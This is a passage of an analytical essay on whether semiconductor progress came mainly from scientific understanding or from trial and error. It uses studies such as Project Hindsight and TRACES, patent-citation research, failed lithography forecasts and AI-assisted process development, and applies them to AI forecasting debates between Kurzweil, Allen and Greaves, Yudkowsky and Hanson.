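The US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending was paying off. In the mid-1960s, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a field artillery computer. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how each team looked for parts that used knowledge absent from the previous system of the same type. Starting with the part's designer, they traced the idea back through people and documents to its originator. They recorded each step as an event, defined as a new idea and the work that tested it.

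*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) reports that improvements came from many innovations working together, only about 10 per cent of which existed when engineers designed the earlier system. Of the 710 events the project's teams documented, Sherwin and Isenson classified 91 per cent as technology and 9 per cent as science. Undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a practical problem, accounted for 0.3 per cent, or about two events.

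However, the teams counted only events after 1945. Development of the Bullpup missile began in 1954, so for that missile they could look back only nine years. They found that directed research took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. The teams were therefore bound to miss most research that took that long to become useful.

The count also gave every event the same weight, so the creation of the transistor counted as one event even though many of the systems relied on transistors. The teams left out knowledge that both generations of equipment relied on, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, which engineers learn as students. Isenson, who directed the project, warned readers not to judge basic research by the result. He doubted that people who knew no quantum mechanics could have invented the transistor.

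### TRACES and the length of the window

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, had an interest in a different answer. It commissioned a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology, published as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The researchers traced the events that led to five innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites, and matrix isolation, a technique in which chemists trap reactive molecules in a frozen gas. The events ran from as early as the 1850s until each innovation was introduced. About 70 per cent of them were "non-mission" research, which people did for the sake of knowledge without special regard for its use.

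Ferrites are the case closest to computing. They are magnetic ceramics, and early computers stored each bit in a small ferrite ring. The tracing runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 through work on telecommunications, ceramics and magnetic theory. Activity peaked in the 1930s, and the first commercial use came in the early 1950s. A Hindsight team starting from 1945 would have missed most of this history.

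We can estimate how much the window matters from the timing of the events in TRACES. The last column below assumes that 70 of every 100 events were non-mission research and that the other 30 had the same timing as mission-oriented research, which was aimed at a particular application.

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events in the window | Mission-oriented events in the window | Non-mission share of what remains |
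|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 30 | 70% | 78% | 68% |
| 20 | 30% | 62% | 53% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% | 48% |

A 20-year window removes 70 per cent of the non-mission research, but it also removes many of the other events, so the non-mission share falls only to about half of the remaining events, still far above 0.3 per cent. The window therefore explains part of the disagreement, and other differences between the studies must explain the rest.

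The two studies' results differed partly because they chose different cases. TRACES chose innovations that were new, while Hindsight compared each weapon with a predecessor that did roughly the same job. Hindsight also counted events through development, when engineers solve many small problems, whereas TRACES stopped counting at the point where such work became most common in Hindsight. Classification also affected the results, because the team for each TRACES innovation classified its own events. It could have counted the development of a new material as non-mission research where a Hindsight team would have called it technology. Each study also reached a conclusion that suited its funding agency.

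TRACES is the better guide to the origin of the transistor, which relied on physics from the 1920s and 1930s, while Hindsight is more useful for understanding Moore's law, which describes decades of improvement to a device that already existed. If chips developed as the weapons in Hindsight did, most of the steps from one generation to the next came from directed engineering by people who took the older physics for granted.

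### Science as a map

Neither study shows how science helps when it does. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations of components, rules out paths that cannot work, and gives inventors a reason to continue after failures. They expected science to matter most when components are tightly coupled, meaning that changing one affects the others. When components are independent, an inventor can improve them one at a time with little need for scientific guidance.

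To test this, they used about 17,000 American patents granted in May and June 1990. They measured an invention's usefulness by how often later patents cited it, and its use of science by whether it cited scientific publications. Coupling is harder to measure. The patent office assigns each patent to several technical subclasses, which Fleming and Sorenson treated as its components. For each subclass they calculated

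ease of combination = other subclasses it had appeared with / earlier patents in it.

A patent's coupling is the number of its subclasses divided by the sum of their ease scores. Suppose a patent combines two subclasses, each with 100 earlier patents. If each has appeared with 200 other subclasses, its ease score is 2 and the patent's coupling is 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. If each has appeared with only 20, its ease score is 0.2 and the coupling is 5.

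Patents that cited science tended to describe more useful inventions mainly when coupling was high, which supported the argument. But the measure of coupling is indirect, and inventors may have left two components uncombined because nobody wanted the result. Laboratories that read scientific journals may also be better in other ways.

Chipmaking looks like an extreme case of coupling. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation*, which draws on the same research, notes that an impurity of ten parts per billion can change silicon's resistance more than 10,000-fold. Science should therefore have been more useful to a process engineer than to someone assembling computers from standard parts. This fits the search models, in which blind search is slowest when designs are complex.

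But science can guide engineers only where the relevant theory has been worked out. Snow had a good understanding of the sodium problem, while Intel had only a rough understanding of its new gate insulator. Science is valuable in a chip factory because the steps affect one another, but this also makes the science hard to do, since a theory of one step explains little about how 500 steps interact.

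IBM's engineers found a working plating process for the company's copper wiring by experiment, and modelled it only afterwards. MIT Sloan Management Review nevertheless presents the wiring as a triumph of search guided by science, which shows how easily a writer can credit science with too much.

### What citations can and cannot count

While Fleming and Sorenson studied single inventions, Christopher Benson and Christopher Magee's *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (2015) compared the patents of 28 whole technologies with how fast each technology improved. Technologies tended to improve faster when later patents cited their patents often (importance), when their patents were new (recency), and when those patents built on recent work (immediacy). The best single measure was the average number of citations a patent received within three years, which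 combines importance with immediacy. Its correlation with the rate of improvement was 0.76, so it accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation.

Citing science is not one of the three. Fast-moving technologies seem to differ from slower ones in how quickly inventors build on one another's recent work, which slightly favours the trial-and-error account. The evidence is weak because fast improvement could itself cause inventors to cite recent patents. If a technology improves quickly, its older patents soon become obsolete, whatever the source of the improvement. Basic science might also help every technology in the sample, in which case it would matter a great deal without explaining why some improve faster than others.

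Counting only direct citations also misses science that reached an invention through earlier inventions. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced these longer chains through 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. A patent that cites an article has a distance of 1. A patent that cites no article, but cites a patent that does, has a distance of 2, and so on. Sixty-one per cent of patents linked back to an article, and 80 per cent of articles cited at least once linked forward to a patent. The typical distance was two to four steps. Computer science was among the fields closest to patents, while mathematics was much further away. Patents that cited articles directly tended to have more influence on later patents.

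These figures make it hard to argue that science and invention are separate, but they are weaker evidence that invention depends on science. If every patent cites ten earlier ones, a chain of three steps can reach a thousand patents, and only one of those has to cite an article for the original patent to be linked to science. That article may have had nothing to do with why the invention worked. A citation also doesn't show whether the theory came before the trial, which is the difference between the two accounts of hardware progress.

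Citations also miss a lot of trial and error because chipmakers keep their recipes secret. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, IBM let its researchers publish only general ideas about copper wiring and chose not to apply for patents that would disclose the details. Some of the knowledge still got out when researchers left during the cutbacks of the early 1990s. Competitors caught up within a couple of years of IBM's breakthrough, but by then IBM had shipped more than a million chips. A study of patents would miss much of the knowledge behind this lead.

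Citation counts are just as likely to understate the role of science as to overstate it. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science enters technology mainly in compressed form, through established theories, handbooks and university courses. An engineer who calculates a current from a textbook formula doesn't cite the physicist who derived it. So citation counts leave out both the oldest theory and the most practical know-how, and there is no obvious way to tell which omission is larger.

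### Predicted limits

Forecasts offer a more direct test, because they have dates. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead, in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, used physics to calculate how small a MOSFET could be. They found that two effects set the limit. The gate insulator breaks down if it is too thin for the voltage across it. If the two ends of the channel are too close together, current flows between them even when the gate is set to block it. The smallest transistor that avoided both problems had a channel about a tenth as long as the shortest then in use. Hoeneisen and Mead thought a chip could eventually hold 10 million to 100 million such transistors per square centimetre.

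Intel's first processor, from 1971, had about 19,000 transistors per square centimetre. The Pentium 4 of 2000 had about 19 million, which was within the predicted range. By 2015 the densest logic chips had more than a billion, at least ten times the top of that range.

Hoeneisen and Mead's calculation was a very good guide to the next three decades. Practical experience was a worse one, since engineers laughed at Dennard's 20-nanometre insulator that same year. But the calculation failed as a limit, and this counts somewhat against the scientific-understanding account because Hoeneisen and Mead derived the limit from physics, not from the tools of the day. The physical laws were sound, but the answer depended on the transistor's voltage and design. Manufacturers later lowered the voltage, thinned the insulator until tunnelling became the main problem, and changed the transistor's shape so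 that the gate kept control of a shorter channel.

Forecasts of the end of optical lithography were less careful. In the late 1970s many specialists expected the technique to reach its limit at lines about 1 micrometre wide, and companies spent heavily on X-rays and electron beams as replacements. Each time optical machines passed the supposed limit, forecasters moved it to a smaller size. Rebecca Henderson (1995), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, attributes the mistake to unexpected progress in lenses and related technologies, and to changes in what chipmakers needed from the machines.

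Even for the light and lens of the first steppers, the resolution formula gives a minimum line width of 0.39 micrometres when k1 is at its minimum, well below the 1 micrometre that forecasters had taken as the limit. The formula also allows for a better lens. The forecasters had mistaken the limits of the best current equipment for a law of nature. They misjudged manufacturing, so their error is not evidence against the optical theory.

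### Missed dates

The industry's forecasts for new processes, by contrast, tended to be too optimistic. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began paying American national laboratories to develop extreme-ultraviolet lithography. They unveiled a full-scale prototype in 2001 and hoped to have the technology in production around 2005, but Samsung and TSMC first used it in volume in 2018 and 2019.

The short wavelength produced finer patterns, as the formula predicted. Researchers also knew from the start that glass and air absorb this light, so the machines would need mirrors and a vacuum. But even a good mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light. After eleven reflections, about 2 per cent is left (0.7^11), so the source has to be extremely bright. Engineers make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. A factory needed around 250 watts, but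 in the early 2010s the sources on customers' machines produced tens of watts at best. Physicists could calculate how much light a factory would need, but not how many years it would take to make a source that bright and keep it running all day. Defect-free masks and suitable light-sensitive coatings also took years to develop.

The delay contributed to Intel's trouble with its 10 nm node. Intel had planned to follow its 14 nm chips of 2014 with 10 nm chips about two years later. In July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, postponed them to the second half of 2017. In April 2018 he moved volume production to 2019 because yields were still too low. Intel had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, a larger increase than usual for one generation. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, it had to expose some layers several times, and each extra exposure could introduce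 a flaw.

TSMC was selling chips of similar density in 2018, also without extreme-ultraviolet light, after taking smaller steps, so no physical limit prevented Intel from making them. Intel had access to the same published science as TSMC and had been the industry's most successful manufacturer for decades, but its engineers still underestimated by about three years how long it would take to get their own manufacturing process working.

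These cases are famous, and people remember failed forecasts better than accurate ones. Davari, Dennard and Shahidi's 1995 forecast about leakage, for example, was close to correct. Project Hindsight provides some evidence from cases that were not chosen because they were famous. For at least three of the systems it studied, Bullpup, Lance and the C-141 aircraft, officials approved development after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the teams' records showed that it did not. About 41 per cent of the events for Lance came after development had begun, as did 60 per cent of those for Minuteman II. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that the assurances were false because designers had extrapolated from their experience of older systems, and that they found out what they didn't know when they tried to build the new one.

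## Whether simulation and AI can replace test wafers

If engineers understood a manufacturing step well enough, they could calculate its result instead of testing it on a wafer. The number of test wafers that simulation can replace is therefore a good measure of how much theory can predict. It also matters for any forecast in which AI speeds up hardware progress, since an AI that could simulate its trials would not have to wait for a factory to run them.

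### What simulators predict and what engineers have to measure

In device simulation, an engineer specifies a finished transistor's shape, doping and voltages, and the program calculates the currents. It solves equations for the electric field and for how electrons and holes drift along the field and spread out from crowded regions. Bardeen and Shockley worked with much the same physics, and it holds in any factory. Engineers can use these calculations to rule out many designs without building them, but the predictions can still be wrong if the factory cannot make the specified shape.

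Process simulation tries to calculate that shape, which is harder. Plasma etching is a typical step. A machine turns a gas into a plasma, a mixture of ions, electrons and reactive molecules, which eats into the exposed parts of the wafer. Many programs represent the surface as the set of points where some function φ equals zero, and move it according to

∂φ/∂t + r|∇φ| = 0,

where r is the speed at which the surface recedes at each point. Once someone supplies r, the rest is computation. Part of r is geometry, because the walls of a deep hole keep some of the plasma away from the bottom, and a program can work out how much. But r also depends on how much material each ion knocks loose and how readily each kind of molecule sticks to the surface. Nobody can read those numbers off the machine's controls, and they can change from one reactor or gas mixture to another.

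So engineers fit them to measurements. Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, did this for the Bosch process, which cuts deep trenches in silicon by alternating between etching and laying down a protective polymer. They had a few real trenches for each of two recipes, and had measured the depth and the angle of the side walls with an electron microscope. They then looked for the internal parameters z that minimised

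(1/N) Σ L(simulated trench, measured trench),

where L is the size of the mismatch and N is the number of trenches in the fit. A language model suggested plausible values at first. Later a quick statistical model screened larger numbers of candidates, and the full simulation checked the ones that passed.

After fitting, the simulator could predict trenches with a different opening or a different number of etching cycles, but only within the same recipe. A new recipe needed a new z. The equation for the moving surface transfers between recipes, but the numbers that go into it do not.

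### A contest between engineers and algorithms

Even if engineers need trials, a computer might choose them better. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, tested this with a game in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). They built a simulated etching machine and did not tell the players how it worked. They used a simulation because a contest on real wafers would have been expensive, and random differences between wafers would have made the result less clear.

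A player had to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. Each recipe set 11 quantities, such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature. The simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, all of which had to meet the target at once. Each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes submitted together cost another $1,000, similar to real costs. About 3 in 100,000 random recipes met the target, so finding one by submitting random recipes one at a time would have cost about $67 million on average.

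The participants were three senior engineers with more than seven years' experience and three junior engineers with less than a year. They used their knowledge of plasmas to choose recipes, and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to get all six measurements into range at the same time. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

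The computers used Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next trial. Kanarik and colleagues ran three such algorithms 100 times each, starting from 32 random recipes and no information about etching. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. To save time, the researchers stopped the losing runs at $105,000, except for one, which finished at $739,000.

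They then had the best engineer start the search and an algorithm finish it. The engineer also narrowed the range of the settings, which alone raised a random recipe's chance of success about ninetyfold, to 0.27 per cent. When the handover came early, the algorithms beat the engineer in only 20 to 43 per cent of runs. At the best handover point, the best algorithm brought the median total cost down to $52,000. With later handovers the cost rose again, because the engineer was still running trials that the algorithm would have chosen better.

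Knowledge of plasmas greatly shortened the search, as the scientific-understanding account would predict. But all six engineers had doctorates in the physical sciences, so the gap between the senior and junior ones probably came more from practice than from textbook theory. Even the winner had to try 84 recipes for one of the hundreds of steps in making a chip. Kanarik and colleagues doubt that the need for data will go away, because the settings interact most strongly close to the target, where an earlier model is least reliable.

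The game could not show whether simulation can replace wafers, because it used a simulation in place of the real process. Kanarik and colleagues adjusted their simulator until it matched real experiments qualitatively. The abstract of *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a later talk about the study, describes the simulator as "not precisely predictive".

### Attempts to need fewer trials

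*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025, one of whom works at Lam) reports a far larger saving on a very similar task. The method trains one neural network to imitate the etching machine and another to work backwards from the hole an engineer wants to the settings that would make it. The second network practises on the imitation, then corrects itself through trials on the machine itself. It needed five trials, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combination of engineer and algorithm and 84 for the senior engineer.

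That comparison is too favourable to the new method. Gu and colleagues took the figures of 20 and 84 from the 2023 study, and their "machine" was also a simulation, using data they had generated. The count of five leaves out the data used to train the imitation, which in a factory would have to come from wafers. Two of the gas flows in the winning recipe also lay outside the ranges that either group of Lam's engineers had searched. That could be a discovery, or the generated data may behave differently from a plasma.

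Physical experiments give more modest results. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* describes an algorithm that searched for good conditions for growing thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor, by varying the temperature, the power and two gas flows. The researchers extracted a rule from its results, and a person then followed the rule without the algorithm, adjusting one setting after another. After 58 runs, the person had films almost as good as the algorithm's best. The rule came from trial and error, but once written down, it could guide later work much as a theory would. Still, 58 runs is a lot for four settings, and a factory process has many more settings.

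Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*. They argue that progress will increasingly depend on how many physical trials engineers can replace with trustworthy simulation, and that wafers will mostly serve to calibrate and check the models. This is a forecast, and their supporting examples mostly concern single steps or devices. Their view of the present is close to the trial-and-error account, because they think wafer experiments, large simulation runs, measurement and long qualification tests now take up most of the time and money in developing an advanced chip.

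### Whether faster chips speed up chip design

Engineers run their simulations on the chips the industry makes, so better chips might bring the next ones sooner. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or received sealed ones from 2018. He guessed that very little would change, and that a doubling might take 17 or 19 months instead of 18.

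He contrasted this with imaginary engineers who are themselves software running on the chips they design. If a doubling takes 18 months of the engineers' own time, the next takes 9 months by the calendar, because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes 4.5. In Yudkowsky's notation, y is the time the engineers have experienced and the speed of computers is e^y, so

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t).

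This becomes infinite at a finite date C. In the step-by-step version, all the doublings fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky did not consider the scenario realistic and noted that physical limits would stop it. The derivation also assumes that the engineers' instruments and robots speed up along with their thinking. This assumption determines the result for process development, because faster thinking does not make a furnace run faster.

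Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, including two years in its process engineering area, replied that Yudkowsky was wrong about real engineers. He thought progress was probably close to proportional to computing power. Designers have to find the paths through a chip that limit its speed and check each fix by simulation, and a better simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how heavily they relied on simulation, and asked for a rough number. Harris guessed that computers from ten years in the future would make the design cycle hundreds of times faster.

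He also assumed, conservatively, that they would have no effect on process development, where much of the physical experimentation would not go any faster. Since the process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, he expected Intel to use the extra computing power for more radical designs. His answer is roughly consistent with Yudkowsky's guess about the number of transistors, but contradicts it about what designers do with them.

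The history of clock speeds is evidence against the broader claim that computing power set the pace. In a 2012 discussion, a critic of Harris pointed out that if Intel had depended on how fast one processor could run a simulation, Moore's law should have faltered when clock speeds levelled off, but it continued. Intel must therefore have been able to spread the work over many processors, so it could have bought more of them and got ahead of the trend. A defender answered that a large cluster is expensive, and that a company that waits a year or two can buy machines twice as fast. That is a sensible reason not to buy a cluster, but it means computing time was one cost among several rather than a fixed limit.

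In the critic's example, each year of progress consists of 11 months of human work and one month of computation. If AI did the human work instantly but nobody could shorten the computation, the year would shrink to a month, so progress could be at most 12 times faster. If instead the computation became instant and people worked at the same speed, the year would shrink only to 11 months. Yudkowsky can therefore be right that faster computers make little difference to human engineers, even if simulation would be the main constraint on a very fast AI.

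The second row of this table adds four months of waiting for test wafers. That number is only an illustration.

| How the 12 months are spent | Human work 10 times faster | Human work instant | Simulation instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 human work, 1 simulation | 5.7 times | 12 times | 1.09 times |
| 7 human work, 1 simulation, 4 wafers | 2.1 times | 2.4 times | 1.09 times |

### AI in chip design

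AI has made more progress in designing chips than in manufacturing them, largely because a computer can check a design. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system, which they later named AlphaChip, could arrange a chip's large blocks within hours, at least as well as human experts. Academics who tried to reproduce the work got better results from older methods, and the Google team replied that the academics had skipped the advance training used in the original work. Google says it has used AlphaChip for several generations of its AI chips. Even if all of Google's claims are true, AlphaChip speeds up only one stage of design.

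In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which has language models rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. One of its rewrites removed unnecessary bits from an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the change in a forthcoming AI chip. The designers could verify that the circuit still gave the right answers before it was made, but a process engineer has no comparable way to verify an etching recipe before trying it on a wafer.

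*VPEvolve* (2026) applies language models to a task closer to the factory. Lithography does not reproduce a mask exactly, so engineers distort the mask's pattern to print the right shape, following a set of rules for each layer. Ordinary tuning methods can adjust settings listed in advance, but engineers also add rules when they find a pattern that prints badly. The system gives a language model the process manuals, the layout around each error, the means to edit the rules, and ten runs of a commercial tool per test case. The scores come from that tool rather than printed wafers, so they depend on how accurately the tool models a real process.

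Faster design may not bring chips to market sooner. When asked about automated placement, a hardware engineer expected companies to use the time they saved for more design work, because the industry is used to a new generation every year or two. He also thought checking designs would remain slow.

### Whether faster desk work would produce more chips

An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the United States has estimated how much a far stronger AI could speed up the growth of chip manufacturing capacity. He supposes that the AI does all the office work people now do on computers, at ten times human speed. In one industry forecast, capacity for advanced chips grows by 14 per cent a year. He thinks the AI would raise that to between 16.8 and 18.2 per cent over the next two or three years. After three years, the industry would have 8 to 11 per cent more capacity than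 without the AI. The estimate includes humanoid robots, which he expects to add little because advanced factories are automated apart from maintenance and repair.

Most of his reasons are about waiting. A wafer can take months to pass through a factory, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some defects appear only when the factory runs at full volume, so nobody knows to simulate them beforehand. New concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, and tests for slow failures in equipment run for weeks or months. The AI could analyse each result and plan the next trial almost at once, but it would still have to wait for the wafers.

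He also points to the supply of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. He puts ASML's output at about 65 a quarter in one place and about 65 a year in another. ASML's accounts show sales of 44 in 2024, so the quarterly figure must be a mistake, perhaps taken from its sales of all lithography machines. The yearly figure is the right order of magnitude. The correction helps his argument, because the machines are scarcer than the quarterly figure implies.

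The engineer calls his figure of 20 to 30 per cent "ultimately a guess" and does not derive it from the delays he lists, which would allow a larger effect. Suppose a factory needs 18 months to get a new process working, in six three-month rounds of trials. An AI that learned enough from each round to need only three rounds would save nine months, even if wafers moved through the factory no faster. Lam's experiment, in which an algorithm halved the cost of finding a recipe, makes such a reduction conceivable for a single step, but nobody has shown it for a whole process.

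He would change his mind if a simulation could predict yield without any wafers, but nothing published since 2023 comes close. He would also change it if ASML increased its output from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, if concrete could harden fully in hours, or if there were a new way to print fine patterns without ASML's machines. He would also reconsider if someone found past cases in which automation removed the need for physical trials in a similarly complex industry.

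His estimate concerns how many chips factories make and leaves out how good the chips are. The computing power that the industry adds each year is roughly

number of wafers × computing power per wafer.

If the number of wafers grows by 14 per cent a year and the computing power of each by 25 per cent, total computing power grows by about 43 per cent. Raising the growth in wafers to 18 per cent lifts the total only to about 48 per cent. If AI-assisted design doubled the growth in computing power per wafer to 50 per cent, the total would grow by 71 per cent, with no extra factories. Tensor cores and shorter number formats were improvements of this kind, which designers could add without waiting for a new process. But designers can gain only a limited amount from the same transistors, and smaller ones require a new process node, which engineers still have to develop on test wafers.

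## What forecasters infer from hardware history about AI

Forecasters who use hardware history to predict AI usually start from the price-performance curve and pay little attention to the experiments on test wafers that helped produce it. The simplest method is to extend the curve until a cheap computer matches the brain's computing power, and expect human-level AI at about that date. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster in this tradition, expects that by about 2045 machines will be so far beyond human intelligence that nobody can predict what happens next. He calls this event the singularity.

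### Allen and Greaves on the need for science

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, replied that faster hardware would not be enough. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), by a group that studies AI forecasts, sets out their argument roughly like this:

1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as better hardware.
2. There are three ways to get that software: understand the brain scientifically, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
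3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of neuroscience, which is unlikely.
4. Duplicating a brain from a scan also takes understanding, because someone has to know how the scanned parts behave.
5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch, and it is not improving exponentially.

Allen and Greaves gave two reasons for expecting slow progress. The first is that important discoveries in neuroscience come irregularly and unpredictably. The second is what they called the "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. AI Impacts objects that neither reason can be used to estimate a date without some measure of how far the science has to go and how fast it is moving. It adds that even slow progress might be enough by 2045.

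According to the argument, nobody can build the AI software until theory explains it, which is a stricter version of the scientific-understanding account of chips. Chip history gives some reason to doubt this. IBM sold chips with copper wiring for years while it was probably wrong about why the plating filled the trenches. Cannon (2011) made a similar objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had an answer to that objection in step 4.

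### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen and Greaves had apparently not read his book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints his main arguments, including a comparison of technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. Similarly, he argues, the overall trend in price-performance is predictable even though each research project is not.

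This works only if the projects are fairly independent. Suppose 10,000 projects each contribute a random amount of progress, with a standard deviation equal to the average contribution. If the projects are independent, the standard deviation of their total is only about 1 per cent of the average total, because the relative deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of projects. But if every pair has a correlation of 0.04, the deviation is about 20 per cent, and adding more projects barely reduces it.

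Allen and Greaves were in effect claiming that every AI project depended almost entirely on the same missing theory of cognition. If they were right, averaging over many projects would not make progress more predictable. In using the gas analogy, Kurzweil assumed that the projects were not so dependent on one theory, which was the point in dispute. He had much better evidence for hardware, where forecasters have decades of cost data, than for software.

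He also replied to the objection that trends such as Moore's law eventually stop. Engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. As they approached that limit, the pressure to find a replacement grew, and the transistor took over and continued the larger trend. Such pressure can attract money and researchers, but it cannot guarantee that a replacement exists. When clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, the industry had a strong incentive to restore the old rate of increase but failed to do so.

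Kurzweil's third argument was that the brain must be simpler than it looks. It has around 100 trillion connections, but he estimated that the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for it, so most of the wiring must consist of repeated patterns. Experience adds much more information, but he pointed out that AI systems can learn too. This is a reasonable argument about how much there is to discover, but it is weak evidence of how long the discovery will take, because a short design can be very hard to find.

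### What language models showed

Large language models are a fairly direct test of this dispute. Developers take a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, and have a computer adjust the numbers until the network is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. They did this without a theory of human cognition and without copying a brain, and they still cannot explain in detail how a trained model arrives at most of its answers. Progress came from building from scratch, the route that Allen and Greaves dismissed in step 5.

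One of their examples is out of date. They wrote that the best medical programs contained detailed knowledge of the human body but could not infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. Language models answer such questions easily. A reader commenting on *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* suspected that human-level AI would be close by the time a machine could make this inference, but people still disagree about how far off it is.

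So Allen and Greaves were wrong that software this flexible required a deep prior understanding of cognition. Their conclusion about 2045 may still be right, since the date is nearly two decades away and the remaining steps could require that understanding even though the earlier ones did not.

Kurzweil's forecast held up better, though he did not foresee how AI would progress. He wanted researchers to work out what the brain's modules do and use that to guide AI. He did note that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things, and this described the next decade better than his own plan did. His curve also could not give a date. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the computing power a task requires keeps changing as algorithms improve, so there is no fixed threshold for hardware to cross.

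### Many small innovations or a few deep insights

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts ("foom" is the sound of an AI taking off). Yudkowsky thought that such a takeoff might last weeks or even hours. Much depended on whether existing AI was separated from human-level AI by a handful of deep ideas or by thousands of small improvements. A team or machine that found a handful of deep ideas could get far ahead, but no single team could make thousands of small improvements alone.

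Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build still better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have become extraordinarily productive, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next improvement, and Engelbart's tools helped his engineers without improving their brains.

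Yudkowsky inferred, mainly from evolution, that better mental algorithms can bring enormous gains without enormous amounts of extra hardware. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans landed on the Moon. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, attributes this gap in achievement to culture instead. He argues that once people had language, they could accumulate discoveries across generations without needing a great improvement in brain design. Yudkowsky accepts that language may have been a one-time threshold, but doubts that we have already crossed every such threshold.

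Chip history supports Hanson's view of how improvements accumulate and spread. A new process node combines hundreds of steps from many companies, and IBM's lead in copper wiring lasted only a couple of years. However, the size of an insight doesn't determine where it came from. Frosch and Derick's protective oxide was a major advance that began with an accident, and a physicist can derive a tiny improvement from theory. Hanson could therefore be right about small innovations whether or not chip engineers worked mainly by trial and error.

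AI research since the debate has given each of them something to claim:

- Hanson thought Cyc, a huge database of facts that people enter by hand, was a promising approach. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless, and he was right. By 2011 Hanson allowed that the project might have collected the wrong content or used the wrong format.
- Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. A year later, a neural network running on graphics processors started the boom in deep learning. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. Nobody can rule that out, but researchers made their progress with vastly more computing power.
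- In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that a good architecture can do without accumulated human knowledge. Hanson considered it weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools might do this. The most general systems, language models, learn from a large share of everything people have written.

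Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, an early large language model, had a simpler design and more general abilities than even he had argued for, and that Hanson's view had not allowed for such a system. He said researchers used so much computing power because their own limitations had kept them from finding anything better. That may be true, but it is hard to test, and a forecaster in 2008 needed to predict what researchers with those limitations would do. Hanson's emphasis on computing and content was more useful for that prediction, although he misjudged which content would matter.

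### What Moore's law shows about returns to thinking

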